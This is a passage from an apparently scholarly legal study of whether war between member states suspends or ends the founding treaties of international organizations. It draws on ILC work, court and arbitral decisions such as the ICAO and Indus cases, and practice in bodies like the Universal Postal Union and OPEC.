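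Suppose instead that four states set up a centre that operates imaging satellites. All four receive the images, which their farm ministries use to estimate harvests and their armies use to watch borders. The founding treaty runs for fifteen years and does not mention war. Then two members attack each other.

The comparison with permanent regimes is much weaker here. The founders set up the centre for a limited time and did not design it for use in war. Half the parties are fighting, so the centre's founding treaty gains little from the Commission's policy of softening the effect of war on treaties with many parties at peace.

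The case law behind the category raises a further difficulty. In *Meyer's Estate* (1951), one of the decisions that the International Law Commission relies on, an American appellate court considered "dispositive" treaties, those that settle rights in property or territory. It found that enforcing them was not incompatible with the nation's safety or with carrying on the war. A duty to supply the enemy with new images of one's own troops is hardly compatible with either.

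The centre's defenders can reply that military importance doesn't defeat a treaty by itself, since the neutralization treaties survived even though McNair called them "certainly political". But Belgium's neutrality was a rule for wartime, and nothing in the satellite treaty suggests that its founders expected the centre to serve two armies at war with each other. The reply is more convincing if it is limited to the centre's existence, because two members can fight without the centre ceasing to be a legal person or losing ownership of its satellites.

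Item (j) covers the United Nations and the satellite centre alike. This lends some support to the view of the United States, the African Group and Israel that general factors would have been better than a list. Under the factors alone, the UN Charter would still pass easily because of its purpose and its number of parties. The satellite treaty would lose a presumption that it might need, so item (j) makes the most difference in the cases where the argument for it is weakest.

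The categories also left out some treaties. In the 2005 debate at the International Law Commission, Mr Yamada observed that the Hague and Geneva Conventions did not fit draft article 7, which then contained the list. That article described treaties operating in peacetime, whereas the conventions became operative only in war. The Commission could fill a gap by adding a category, and treaties on the law of war now come first in the annex. A category that covers too much is harder to fix, because somebody has to distinguish among the treaties within it.

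The annex still has a practical defence. The International Law Commission explained that treaties vary too widely for more specific guidance on assessing their nature and purpose, so it offered the list instead. Even a rough presumption is useful to the two members at peace, because with it they don't have to prove from first principles that their satellite centre still exists.

The lack of contrary evidence is weak support because few states report what they do, and the Commission admits that it is unlikely to receive much information from them. The British letter of January 1948, with its rule of suspension between enemies, is also partly contrary evidence. The Foreign Office gave as examples the 1919 air navigation convention and various postal and telegraphic conventions. The 1919 convention had created a permanent international commission, and the main postal convention was also the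 founding treaty of the Universal Postal Union, so the British rule evidently applied to founding treaties too.

### Clauses that create organs and duties between members

Separating a founding treaty's clauses into two kinds removes much of this uncertainty. *Institutional clauses* create the organization and its organs, settle who votes, and give the organization legal personality. Other clauses impose duties that members owe one another. In the satellite treaty, one article sets up a council with a vote for each member, and another obliges each member to let the others' engineers work at its ground station.

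Neither the Institute nor the Commission draws this distinction in its rules, but the commentary gives it some support. The International Law Commission notes that perhaps "only the subject matter of particular provisions" of a listed treaty implies that they continue. *Meyer's Estate* also refers to dispositive *parts* of treaties. The Commission's reason for including founding treaties, the organization's separate personality, applies most clearly to the institutional clauses. The clauses on the council and on legal status give the centre a personality and a way to act. The ground-station duty could stand in an ordinary treaty between four states with no organization. It would be odd if the duty became much harder to suspend merely because the drafters had put it in the same document as the council.

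One argument against confining the presumption to institutional clauses is that item (j) lists "treaties", not clauses. Another is that states also join organizations for what the other members promise to do, and an intact council with nothing to administer is of little use to them. The separability rule in article 11 of the 2011 articles may help protect those promises. If access to all four ground stations was an essential basis of the other members' consent, the belligerent cannot suspend its duty to provide access separately from the rest of the treaty. It would have to seek suspension of the whole treaty and overcome the presumption in item (j).

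This argument can harm the organization by turning a limited request into a challenge to the whole treaty. The two members at peace might prefer to let the enemies bar each other's engineers during the war and keep the rest of the treaty in force. Article 11 allows that if all the parties agree.

Contributions fall between the two kinds of clause. A member owes its share of the budget to the centre, not directly to its enemy. According to the Foreign Office's letter of 1948, war suspends treaties between belligerents because the end of normal relations makes performance impossible. That reason doesn't apply to a bank transfer to an organization in a third state. A belligerent could still object that its money pays for pictures that help the enemy, but that objection rests on self-defence or the organization's activities, not on impossibility.

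The 2011 articles may not govern a member's payments to the organization. They deal with relations between states, and the International Law Commission excluded relations between a state and an organization that arise under the same treaty. The Commission made that exclusion when discussing treaties to which an organization is a party, and an organization is not normally a party to its own founding treaty. A member that stops paying might still argue that the articles do not cover its debt to the organization. If that argument succeeded, the organization's own financial rules would determine what the member owes.

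On balance, the presumption that treaty obligations continue during war is strong for the institutional clauses, fairly strong for duties owed to the organization, and weak for duties that two enemies owe each other directly. Even where it is weak, a belligerent that wants to keep out enemy engineers must still give notice.

Self-defence is the belligerent's best argument, although the Commission leaves some doubt about how it applies to founding treaties. Its commentary on article 14 makes the right to suspend in self-defence subject to articles 6 and 7, and article 7 refers to the annex. A supporter of the satellite centre could therefore claim that item (j) limits the attacked state's right. But the Commission's only examples are treaties designed for war, such as the Geneva Conventions. The attacked state would answer that a duty to admit enemy engineers has nothing in common with those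 treaties, and it would probably prevail.

### What the Commission leaves to the organization's own rules

In paragraph 67 the Commission sets aside three "ancillary questions": whether members continue to take part in the organization's activities, whether the war stops those activities, and whether the organization dissolves. The organization's own rules govern all three. Those rules include the founding treaty and, under the usual legal definition, the organs' decisions and the organization's established practice.

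"Ancillary" is a surprising word for the questions the satellite centre's director needs answered on the morning after the attack. She already assumes that the founding treaty exists. She needs to know whether to send both armies their pictures, whether both delegates may vote on next year's budget, and whether the council can order a shutdown. Item (j) answers none of these questions. It mainly helps her against a member that claims the centre no longer exists or that the war has released everybody from the treaty. The members can still dissolve the centre under its own rules.

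The director may find answers in the founding treaty, for example in a clause on war. If the treaty lets the council suspend a member by a two-thirds vote, the council can do so, but a council of four needs three votes and the two members at peace have only two. If the treaty does not cover a question, the Commission has referred it to rules that contain no answer.

In that case the organs have to interpret the treaty themselves. *Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes*, Arsanjani's report for the Institut de Droit International, shows that they have wide freedom to do so. Unlike other multilateral treaties, founding treaties create organs with their own identity, which interpret the treaty almost daily in their work. Because drafters tend to use general language and formal amendments are difficult to pass, organizations have adapted their treaties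 through interpretation, sometimes to the point of amending them informally. Review by the International Court of Justice is rare and advisory, and it requires the organization's consent.

This freedom may be useful in wartime. According to Arsanjani, an interpretation is authoritative if the members generally accept it, even if some disagree. In an organization of 150 states, the members at peace could agree that the council may meet by video or move a conference away from the front, and two belligerents could not prevent it.

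The two belligerents make up half of the satellite centre's membership, and it is hard to see what "generally accept" could mean if both object. This mechanism gives large organizations flexibility, but it could leave a small one unable to adapt.

Interpretation is also less useful for excluding an enemy state. Arsanjani found that organizations have been cautious with provisions that limit their own powers. At the United Nations, only a formal amendment could restrict members' rights or create new ways of suspending or expelling them. An organ that took away a belligerent's vote without a clause authorizing it would go beyond that practice, and that state could argue with some justification that the decision was void.

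Arsanjani also stresses that organizations function only while their members broadly agree on how to run them. If that agreement fails, an organization may stop working properly or dissolve, and forcing an outside interpretation on its members could have the same result. Item (j) cannot make members agree, and the centre's satellites could go out of service one after another while its founding treaty is still in force.

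## What courts and tribunals have decided

The codified rules rest partly on court decisions, most of which began with a claim to land, money or entry into a country. The judges had to decide whether a particular treaty obligation between two states survived a war between them, and their answers changed a good deal over two centuries. The cases seldom involved an international organization.

### National courts: from whole treaties to single clauses

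In 1817, in *The Louis*, the British High Court of Admiralty ruled on whether a British ship could lawfully seize a French slave ship in peacetime. The judge, Sir William Scott, remarked that treaties are "perishable things" whose obligations disappear with the first hostility. The court did not have to decide whether any treaty had survived a war, so his remark is little more than evidence of what lawyers then believed.

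Six years later, the US Supreme Court took a different view in *Society for the Propagation of the Gospel v. Town of New Haven* (1823). An English missionary society claimed land in Vermont that the state had given to a town. The peace treaty of 1783 protected British property, but Britain and the United States had since fought the War of 1812. The Court found for the society, holding that treaties which provide for permanent rights, and which deal with war as well as peace, do not end when war comes but are at most "suspended while it lasts".

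In *Techt v. Hughes* (1920), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court turned this into a test for individual clauses. A New York woman had become an Austro-Hungarian subject by marriage, and her father died leaving land in the city shortly after the United States declared war on Austria-Hungary. A treaty of 1848 allowed each country's nationals to inherit land in the other. As Zrilič (2022) explains in *Armed Conflicts and the Law of Treaties*, Cardozo asked whether the clause was "inconsistent with the policy or safety of the nation in the emergency of war". If it was, the parties had presumably meant it only for peacetime. He held that the woman could rely on the treaty, since letting a resident inherit her father's land did not endanger anybody.

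The US Supreme Court reached the opposite result on a different kind of promise in *Karnuth v. United States* (1929). The Jay Treaty of 1794, between Britain and the United States, allowed people to cross freely between the two countries' territories in North America. Two people living in Canada invoked that clause against American immigration law when they tried to cross the border to look for work. The Court held that the War of 1812 had ended the clause. In a passage that the International Law Commission quotes, it listed the obligations generally agreed to survive war: rules made for war, treaties on cession and boundaries, rights to hold and pass on land, and provisions that "represent completed acts". It placed treaties of friendship and alliance among those that war annuls. A right to cross the border requires continuing performance, so it fits poorly among the obligations that survive.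 The Court described the law on the subject as "still in the making".

*Clark v. Allen* (1947) applied the compatibility test to the Second World War. A Californian had left her estate to relatives in Germany, and a 1923 treaty let Germans inherit American land. The Supreme Court held that the treaty's clause on land had survived the war. Inheritance by enemy nationals did not conflict with wartime policy, because the government could seize what they inherited.

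The International Law Commission concluded from the case law that courts no longer treat suspension for the length of the war as the normal result. It read the cases as now limiting termination to political treaties and to treaties incompatible with hostilities or with national policy in wartime. Most of the leading cases behind this conclusion are American, and judges in continental Europe disagreed with one another.

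French judges disagreed about a 1930 convention that gave Italians in France many of the same rights as French citizens. During the war, the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, let an Italian landlord rely on the convention, reasoning that a private-law arrangement about leases had nothing to do with the fighting. In *Lovera v. Rinaldi* (1949), a dispute about a farm lease, the same court sitting in full held that the convention had lapsed when Italy went to war with France in 1940. Courts elsewhere took a position between these two. Zrilič cites *Utermöhlen* (Netherlands, 1948) and *Lanificio Branditex* (Italy, 1971) for the view that war can suspend some treaty provisions by making them inoperative in practice.

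Unlike the two-party treaties in the American and French cases, the treaty in *Masinimport v. Scottish Mechanical Light Industries* (1976) had many parties. It was the 1927 convention on enforcing foreign arbitral awards, which a Romanian trading company wanted to use against a Scottish firm. Britain and Romania had fought on opposite sides in the Second World War, but the Scottish court allowed the company to use the convention because war does not end "multipartite law-making treaties". The ruling gives some support to the view that a founding treaty, which also has many parties, survives war. The support is limited because each country's courts can apply a convention on arbitral awards separately, without the two governments having to run an organization together.

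### India's appeal against the aviation council

The decision that comes closest to addressing a founding treaty between enemies is the International Court of Justice's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (1972). The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now the UN's agency for civil aviation, and gives each member's civil aircraft certain rights to fly over the others' territory. India and Pakistan were parties to both the Convention and a companion treaty, the Transit Agreement, which grants similar rights.

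Fighting between the two countries interrupted these flights in August 1965 and ended the following month. Early in 1966 they agreed to resume overflights on the same basis as before the hostilities, but then disagreed about what that basis was. Pakistan believed that the two treaties applied again, so its aircraft could cross India without asking. India maintained that the war had suspended the treaties, that they had not come back into force, and that a "special regime" now required Pakistani aircraft to get India's permission.

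This disagreement became a formal dispute only in 1971, after hijackers diverted an Indian aircraft to Pakistan. On 4 February India banned Pakistani civil aircraft from its airspace. A month later Pakistan complained to the ICAO Council, the organization's governing body. Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, the Council decides any disagreement between members about the "interpretation or application" of the Convention that they cannot settle by negotiation. Members cannot vote on a dispute to which they are parties.

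India objected that the Council had no jurisdiction. The Council rejected the objection in July 1971, and India appealed to the International Court of Justice under Article 84. The two countries fought another, much larger war that December, while the appeal was pending. Lawyers for both still appeared in The Hague the following June to argue about the meaning of the treaties.

India argued that the treaties had ended or been suspended between it and Pakistan, either because of the hostilities in 1965 or because Pakistan had committed a material breach over the hijacking. It said that nobody can interpret or apply a treaty that is not operating. It also said that whether a treaty has ended is a separate question from what the treaty means, and that general international law, not the two treaties, governed that question. The Council could deal only with disputes about interpretation or application,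 so in India's view it had nothing to decide.

The Court held, by fourteen votes to two, that the Council had jurisdiction. Without finding India's contentions wrong, it noted that Pakistan disputed them and that no competent body had yet ruled on them. If merely claiming to have suspended a treaty could remove the Council's jurisdiction, a state could always prevent the only body able to review the suspension from doing so. Every jurisdiction clause of this kind would become "potentially a dead letter". One purpose of such a clause may be to let a body test whether a suspension is valid.

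Pakistan, for its part, had argued that India could not appeal under Article 84 while claiming that the Convention was not in force. The Court rejected Pakistan's objections by thirteen votes to three. It reasoned that a state must be free to use a jurisdiction clause without giving up its case on the main dispute, because otherwise no court could decide whether the treaty was still operating. The Court also observed that India claimed only a suspension between itself and Pakistan, which is different from claiming that a multilateral treaty is no longer in force.

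The Council's jurisdiction still required a real disagreement about the treaties' meaning, and the Court had no trouble finding one:

- Pakistan accused India of breaching Article 5 of the Convention, on the right to fly over other members' territory.
- India accused Pakistan of a material breach, which nobody could assess without identifying an essential provision that Pakistan had violated.
- The "special regime", if it existed, had to be consistent with Articles 82 and 83, which restrict separate arrangements between members.
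- The parties disagreed about Article 89, the Convention's clause on war, and the Court said that this alone would have been enough.

The judgment fits well with the distinction between institutional clauses and duties that members owe each other. India's notices in 1971 dealt with overflights, not with the treaties as a whole. In its written pleading, India claimed that the treaties were suspended "wholly or in any event in relation to overflights" and certain landings. Allowing overflight is a duty between members that is hard to perform between enemies. The Council's power to hear disputes belongs to the organization. The Court did not draw this distinction, but under its ruling the Council could hear the case whatever had happened to the right to fly.

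The judgment left open whether the hostilities of 1965 had suspended anything, because the Court considered that a question for the Council. The Council never answered it, because the two governments settled the dispute in 1976. The ruling also depends on Article 84. If a founding treaty gives no organ or court the power to decide disputes, there is no jurisdiction to preserve. ICAO's Council could deal with the complaint because it had enough members without the two opposing states, which could not vote. In the four-member satellite centre, the same voting rule would leave two states to judge the other two.

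### The Indus rulings

The problem arose again between India and Pakistan in 2025, this time over the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which sets out how each may use the Indus river system. Disputes under the treaty go to a neutral expert, who is an engineer, or to a court of arbitration made up of lawyers and engineers. In August 2016 Pakistan began an arbitration about the design of Indian hydroelectric plants. It was still going on when gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Jammu and Kashmir, on 22 April 2025. India accused Pakistan of supporting cross-border terrorism, which Pakistan denied, and on 23 April India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance". The two states exchanged military strikes from 6 to 10 May.

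"Abeyance" is not a term in the law of treaties, as Pakistan pointed out in its reply. India neither said it was suspending the treaty nor invoked the Vienna Convention's rules on suspension, although it complained of changed circumstances such as population growth and the need for clean energy. The arbitrators asked both governments whether any of this affected the case, but only Pakistan answered. Among many other arguments, it relied on three types of treaty in the annex to the 2011 articles: those on permanent regimes, shared rivers and the peaceful settlement of disputes.

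In the *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (27 June 2025), the Court of Arbitration held that India's announcement had no effect on its power to continue. It based this on the treaty itself and did not need the 2011 articles. Under Article XII(4), the treaty remains in force until the two governments end it by another ratified treaty, and no provision allows one of them to suspend it. The treaty's purpose also includes the final settlement of disputes, and the arbitrators found it hard to see how that could work if either side could halt a case by itself.

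The arbitrators then confirmed the result with customary law, under which jurisdiction depends on the situation on the day a case begins, and later events do not remove it unless the parties agree otherwise. They cited several judgments of the International Court of Justice for this rule and quoted the 1972 ruling at length. They expressly left open what "abeyance" meant and whether breach, changed circumstances or anything else could justify a suspension.

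The rule about the date of filing is narrower than the reasoning of 1972, although the arbitrators used the two together. Pakistan had filed its Indus case more than eight years before India's announcement, so the rule protected it completely. In 1971, however, India closed its airspace a month before Pakistan complained, so Pakistan needed the broader 1972 reasoning that an unproven suspension does not disable the clause for settling disputes. A member that its enemy shuts out of a joint facility would usually need that reasoning too, since it would have had no reason to start a case before the war.

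Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claimed in *Pakistan welcomes the Supplemental Award announced by the Court of Arbitration* (2025) that the award vindicated its view that the Indus Waters Treaty "remains valid and operational". The award's reasoning gives this claim some support, because the arbitrators took Article XII(4) to mean that neither side could alter the treaty's rights and obligations by itself. But they ruled only on their own competence. India "categorically rejected" the award and did not recognize the tribunal, according to Asia News Network's *Pakistan hails Hague court’s supplemental award in Indus Waters case* (2025).

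The arbitrators continued the case without India. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, the body in The Hague that administers the case, lists an award on the general interpretation of the treaty, issued on 8 August 2025. Another award followed in May 2026, while India still held the treaty in abeyance. According to *Pakistan welcomes PCA’s Supplemental Award upholding Pakistan’s IWT rights, exposing Indian violations*, a report by Pakistan's state news agency, APP, this award upheld Pakistan's position on "maximum pondage", the amount of water that Indian plants may hold back for their operation. A tribunal can therefore keep issuing decisions during a conflict with one of the two parties absent, but by the time of the May 2026 award the rulings had not led India to resume cooperation.

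### Rulings on whether the treaty stopped

Three other decisions address whether the war had stopped the treaty from operating, a question the 1972 judgment avoided. In two of them, judges found that it had or could.

The first is *Racke* (1998), from the European Court of Justice, the European Community's highest court. A 1980 cooperation agreement gave Yugoslav goods favourable tariffs in the European Economic Community. In November 1991, with Yugoslavia at war and breaking up, the Community's Council of ministers suspended those tariffs. Racke, a German wine importer that had to pay the higher duty, challenged the suspension. The European Commission described the Court's reasoning at length in comments that the International Law Commission received in 2008.

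The Court upheld the suspension because of a fundamental change of circumstances. The agreement aimed at broad economic cooperation, so peace in Yugoslavia, and institutions able to carry out that cooperation throughout its territory, had been an essential condition. Racke objected that some trade was continuing and that the Community could have gone on applying the lower tariffs. The Court accepted both points but thought they made no difference, because suspension did not require performance to be impossible and there was "no point" in encouraging trade with a country that was breaking up.

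In *Racke*, an argument that courts almost always reject succeeded, but the case would give little help to a member of an organization. The Court applied a lenient test, asking only whether the Council had made a manifest error, and the Community was not itself at war. Zrilič suggests that the country's dissolution, more than the fighting, radically changed the obligations, and the Court's wording supports him. In most wars between two members of an organization, however, both states still exist afterwards. The European Commission concluded only that the war had given the Community a reason to decide on suspension, not that it had affected the agreement automatically.

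Eritrea and Ethiopia, by contrast, were actual enemies. Under a 1993 protocol, Ethiopia paid pensions to its former state employees who had become Eritreans when Eritrea gained independence. The two countries went to war in 1998, and in 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a tribunal they set up afterwards, held that the war had suspended the protocol. By Zrilič's account, it reasoned that the text did not plainly show an intention to keep the protocol operating in wartime, and that customary law allows a belligerent to cut off financial dealings with its enemy. It would have been unreasonable to presume that Ethiopia had promised substantial cash payments to a state it was fighting.

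The ruling puts the burden on whoever wants the treaty to continue, which is harsher than the 2011 articles. A government that wanted to stop paying its dues to an international organization might well cite it, most plausibly if the dues funded a shared laboratory on enemy territory that employed enemy citizens.

In *Güriş v. Syria* (2020), an international tribunal applied the 2011 articles for the first time and found that the investment treaty between Turkey and Syria had continued. Güriş, a Turkish construction company, had invested in two cement factories in Syria. After the conflict began in 2011, looting, armed attacks and seizure by Kurdish armed groups wrecked the business, and the company claimed compensation under the treaty. Syria argued, among other defences, that the hostilities had suspended the treaty from April 2011 without any need for notice, so the tribunal had no jurisdiction.

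The tribunal considered the lack of notice decisive. It relied on the Vienna Convention's procedure for suspending treaties, which it took to be customary law, and cited the notice rule in the 2011 articles in support. It also treated article 3's rule against automatic suspension as customary law. The tribunal added that Syria would have lost even if it had given notice. The investment treaty guaranteed "full protection and security" and had a clause about losses in armed conflict, and the tribunal inferred from these provisions that the parties meant the treaty to apply in wartime. It also noted that the Commission had treated investment treaties as belonging to one of the types listed in the annex.

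Zrilič criticizes nearly every step of the tribunal's reasoning. He argues that the duty to give notice is not clearly customary law, as *Racke* shows, and he reads the Commission's own notice rule as flexible enough for a state that could not reasonably give notice in the middle of a war. The two clauses on protection and war losses show only that the parties wanted those clauses, not necessarily the whole treaty, to apply in war, and the tribunal never considered whether some provisions might be suspended separately. It looked only at the treaty's subject matter and not at the other factors in article 6, although the treaty had just two parties, the conflict was long and intense, and Syria alleged that Turkey was involved in it. The tribunal also dismissed the pensions ruling because the facts and the treaty were different, without considering whether compensating a hostile state's nationals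 was compatible with Syria's wartime policy.

Much of this is persuasive, but it might not have changed the outcome for Syria. The European Community announced publicly in October 1991 that it would end its agreement if the ceasefire failed, whereas Syria did not tell Turkey about the suspension and raised it only when it was sued. Zrilič also accepts that a guarantee of protection and security continues in wartime. If the company's claim rested on that guarantee, separating the guarantee from the rest of the treaty would have left the claim intact.

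He worries more that tribunals will treat the 2011 articles as settled law and use them to favour continuity without examining the particular war closely. This could affect founding treaties considerably, because a tribunal that reasoned as this one did would find them in the annex and might not ask what the organization does or how many of its members are fighting. Other tribunals are free to disagree, and a single award cannot turn the annex into customary law.

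### Why the cases are thin evidence for organizations

Díaz Barrado (2012) concludes in *Tratados internacionales y conflictos armados* that judicial decisions have clarified parts of the subject but offer no reliable guidance. This is fair even for the cases on private rights under bilateral treaties, which are the majority. It applies more strongly to organizations, because they depend on continued cooperation between governments. A judge in New York can give an heir her land, and a customs office can keep charging a lower tariff, without the enemy government's help. Running a joint laboratory requires both governments to send money and people and make decisions together, and a court order on one person's rights does not test whether they are still bound to do that.

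Only one of the decisions described here, the aviation case, involved an international organization's founding treaty, and it dealt with who could hear the dispute. None decided whether a state at war keeps its seat or vote, or must share an organization's equipment with its enemy. The governments concerned have generally settled such matters among themselves, inside the organizations.

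## What happened to organizations whose members fought

Governments at war have usually decided what happens to a shared organization without a court ruling, so the evidence comes from membership lists, meeting dates and accounts. The table below shows whether, in each case, the founding treaty stayed in force, both enemies kept their seats, the organs met, and money, staff or data still flowed. The last column gives the legal ground for any change.

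The Universal Postal Union sets the rules for mail between countries. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) began as its counterpart for the telegraph. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research is a physics laboratory at Dubna, north of Moscow, and CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

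| Organization and war | Treaty in force? | Both enemies members? | Organs met? | Money, staff, data | Legal ground for any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph union, First World War | Yes, but the victors set terms for applying it with Germany again | Yes | No conference until 1925 | Technical work continued | Peace treaty |
| Universal Postal Union, Second World War | Yes | Yes, until a congress suspended Germany and Japan in 1947 | No congress from 1939 to 1947 | Bureau in Berne kept working | Vote of the congress |
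| League of Nations, Soviet attack on Finland, 1939 | Yes, until the members dissolved the League in 1946 | No | Rarely after December 1939 | Small secretariat remained | Membership rule |
| OPEC, Iran and Iraq, 1980–88 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Secretariat worked; Iraq stayed outside some output agreements | None |
| OPEC, Iraq and Kuwait, 1990–91 | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first without Iraq | UN embargo stopped Iraqi exports | None |
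| ITU, Russia and Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Technical work continued | None |
| ITER, Russia and Ukraine | Yes | Only Russia is a party | Yes | Russian parts and staff still arrived | None |
| Dubna institute, Russia and Ukraine | Yes | No, Ukraine left | Yes | Ukraine's participation ended | Withdrawal |
| CERN, Russia and Ukraine | Yes | Ukraine is an associate member; Russia was an observer | Yes | Work with Russian institutes mostly ended in 2024 | Council vote, then expiry of an agreement |
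| Council of Europe, Russia and Ukraine | Yes | No, the organization removed Russia | Yes | Court still decides older cases against Russia | Membership rule |

None of these founding treaties ended because members fought each other. The effects on members' participation and the organizations' activities varied a great deal, as one would expect if the International Law Commission was right to leave these matters to each organization's own rules.

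### The postal and telegraph unions

The postal union is the most useful of the older cases because nearly every belligerent belonged to it and its founding treaty also required members to carry one another's mail.

Delegates revised the Universal Postal Convention at Buenos Aires in May 1939. They presumably set the date for the new version to take effect while still at peace. It came into force on 1 July 1940, according to UK Parliament's treaty database entry *Universal Postal Convention* (1939), even though Britain and Germany had been at war for ten months.

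The organs fared much worse. Henrich-Franke and Laborie (2018), in *European Union for and by Communication Networks*, find that the postal and telecommunication unions officially stopped their activities in 1940 and that only their permanent bureaus kept working. The telecommunication bureau in Berne, Switzerland, cancelled a conference planned for Rome in 1942. Postal congresses usually met every five years, but none met between the Buenos Aires congress and the 1947 Paris congress. The United Nations' *The Universal Postal Union*, a yearbook chapter on 1947 and 1948, reports that the war prevented a committee set up in 1939 to study transit charges from ever meeting.

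The postal bureau meanwhile went on publishing reference works, including a 1943 edition of the summary of how each country applied the convention and a 1944 table of reduced rates. It had the advantage of being in a neutral country, and a Swiss authority supervised it and advanced the money for its expenses. It also helped that the bureau largely circulated information and cleared accounts between postal administrations. Neither task required members to agree on anything new or, as a congress did, to meet and vote with their enemies.

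Germany set up a rival organization while the union was suspended. In November 1940 German and Italian telecommunication engineers met at Bolzano and discussed a European working group to continue the union's work on technical standards. They also hoped to reduce the influence of American and British manufacturers. In March 1941 the head of the German post wrote to his Soviet counterpart about the group. Hitler ordered a formal international organization instead, partly for propaganda. Fourteen postal and telecommunication administrations, mostly from Germany's allies and countries it occupied, founded the European Postal and Telecommunication Union at Vienna in October 1942. It disappeared when the war ended.

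According to Henrich-Franke and Laborie, the founders of the Vienna union kept it consistent with the conventions of the two worldwide unions. The worldwide conventions therefore remained intact while the technical work was divided between the warring sides. The same could happen to any organization that sets standards or pools research, because a country at war can remain a member while moving its engineers to another body.

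The postal congress finally met in Paris from May to July 1947 and revised the Buenos Aires convention under its own amendment article. The preamble to the new text named Germany and Japan among the contracting countries. A separate protocol barred both from taking part for the time being, and the congress suspended their membership until the "responsible authorities" agreed to restore it. A congress has no reason to suspend a membership that has already lapsed, so the delegates evidently thought that Germany and Japan were still members.

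The suspension is poor evidence that enemy states lose their seats, since the congress also suspended Korea, which had been under Japanese rule and was now under American and Soviet occupation. None of the three countries had a government in full control of its foreign affairs. Spain, which had not been a belligerent, lost its rights at the same congress because of a UN resolution against Franco's government. Italy had fought on Germany's side until 1943, yet it remained a member in the highest class of contributor and won a seat on the new transit committee.

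German and Japanese contributions ended with the suspension rather than the war, on 1 July 1948 according to the United Nations, when the Paris convention took effect. From then on, the bureau charged both countries for its publications. This does not prove that either country paid its share during the war.

Germany was slow to return. The United Nations yearbook for 1953 still listed it as temporarily unable to exercise its membership, while Japan was already sitting on a subcommittee about post office savings banks. A similar delay followed the First World War. According to the ITU's own history, technical work continued throughout that war, but no international meeting took place until the Paris telegraph conference of 1925, almost seven years after the armistice.

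### What the peace treaties did with founding treaties

Victors can write their view of pre-war treaties into the peace. They did so after both world wars, in nearly opposite ways.

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 listed the multilateral economic and technical agreements that would apply between Germany and the victors. The annotated text in the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Treaties (Art. 282 à 295)* contains 26 entries, on subjects from submarine cables to concert pitch. These agreements and those in the following articles "shall alone be applied", which suggests that any other multilateral agreement of this kind no longer applied between Germany and the victors.

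Those lists included several founding treaties, among them the 1905 treaty that created the International Agricultural Institute in Rome and the Metre Convention of 1875, which set up a permanent bureau of weights and measures. A further article covered the postal and telegraph conventions, on the condition that Germany would not refuse its consent to special arrangements of this kind by the new states of Europe. The terms for radio were harsher. If governments concluded a new convention within five years, it would bind Germany even if Germany refused to help draft it.

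The German delegation objected, arguing that all multilateral treaties in force when war broke out should come back into force and be reviewed afterwards. It called accepting future communications treaties in advance "incompatible with the dignity of an independent people". The victors kept most of their text but added the five-year limit on radio.

Even under this approach, the victors wanted Germany back in the technical unions. But they treated its return as theirs to grant on conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that war leaves a founding treaty wholly unaffected. They went further on Samoa, declaring that Germany's special rights there had ended on 4 August 1914, the day Britain declared war.

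Article 44 of the 1947 peace treaty with Italy, in the text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1948), gave each Allied power six months to notify Italy which of its pre-war bilateral treaties it wished "to keep in force or revive", wording that left open whether the war had ended them. This procedure applied only to treaties between two states. The parties had to drop any provision that conflicted with the peace treaty and register the surviving treaties with the United Nations. Any bilateral treaty that an Allied power did not list counted as abrogated.

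Article 44 does not cover multilateral treaties, and the peace treaty has no general rule for them. Gerald Fitzmaurice explained why in a passage Brownlie quotes. The negotiators thought the effect of war on a multilateral treaty was usually fairly obvious from the treaty itself. Detailed provisions would also have been difficult to draft, because there were a great number of such treaties and many had neutral parties. So the negotiators left the matter to general international law, relying on their legal committee's view that such treaties survived.

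The silence on founding treaties supports the view that they survived the war, since the Allies saw no need to revive them. This evidence is weaker because the Allies were motivated by drafting convenience as well as legal conviction, and Fitzmaurice conceded that the position was "actually not quite so simple".

The State Department's letter of January 1948, also in Brownlie's report, treated non-political multilateral treaties as "again in operation" between the United States and Italy once the peace treaty took effect on 15 September 1947. Yet the postal congress had put Italy on its transit committee that summer, before the treaty took effect. Italy's place in the organization evidently did not depend on the peace treaty, though its presence was no doubt easier to accept two years after the war in Europe had ended.

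This practice does not show what happens when all of an organization's members are at war, a gap that matters for small organizations. Even a world war had produced no example. The Foreign Office wrote in 1948 that if *all* the parties to a technical treaty were belligerents, Britain would "probably" regard the treaty as suspended until the peace, but that the case had not yet arisen. Fitzmaurice thought such a treaty should be treated much like a bilateral one.

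Under article 39 of the FCDO's text, Italy also agreed to accept whatever arrangements others made for liquidating the League of Nations and its court. The League had survived the war, and its members dissolved it in April 1946. The Allies wanted Italy bound by the financial and legal results.

The Soviet Union attacked Finland, a fellow member of the League of Nations, on 30 November 1939. On 14 December the League's Council excluded the Soviet Union under article 16 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, which allowed the exclusion of a member that had violated it. Germany, Italy and Japan had already left by giving notice. Each of the four states lost its seat through a rule on membership, and the Covenant remained in force for the other members.

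### OPEC and two Gulf wars

Iran and Iraq both remained members of OPEC throughout their eight-year war. The fighting began in September 1980 and disrupted the organization almost at once. A summit planned for Baghdad that autumn did not take place, and in October Iraqi forces captured Iran's oil minister, Mohammad Javad Tondguyan, near the front. He later died in captivity. Both countries attended the ministers' meeting in Bali that December, where the Iranian delegation placed Tondguyan's portrait in his chair.

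OPEC's main task in those years was to limit how much oil each member sold. Its Statute requires all full members to agree on substantive decisions, so Iran and Iraq could each block the other. Iraq wanted a quota as large as Iran's. When it did not get one in December 1986, the other members adopted an output agreement that left Iraq out. Iran and Iraq received equal quotas of 2.64 million barrels a day only in November 1988, three months after the ceasefire.

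From 1983 to 1988, OPEC's members could not agree on a secretary general, so a deputy, Fadhil al-Chalabi, ran the secretariat in Vienna in an acting capacity. He was from Iraq, and the secretariat served both Iraq and Iran while they were at war. The war was probably not the only cause of the disagreement, since other members had rival interests as well.

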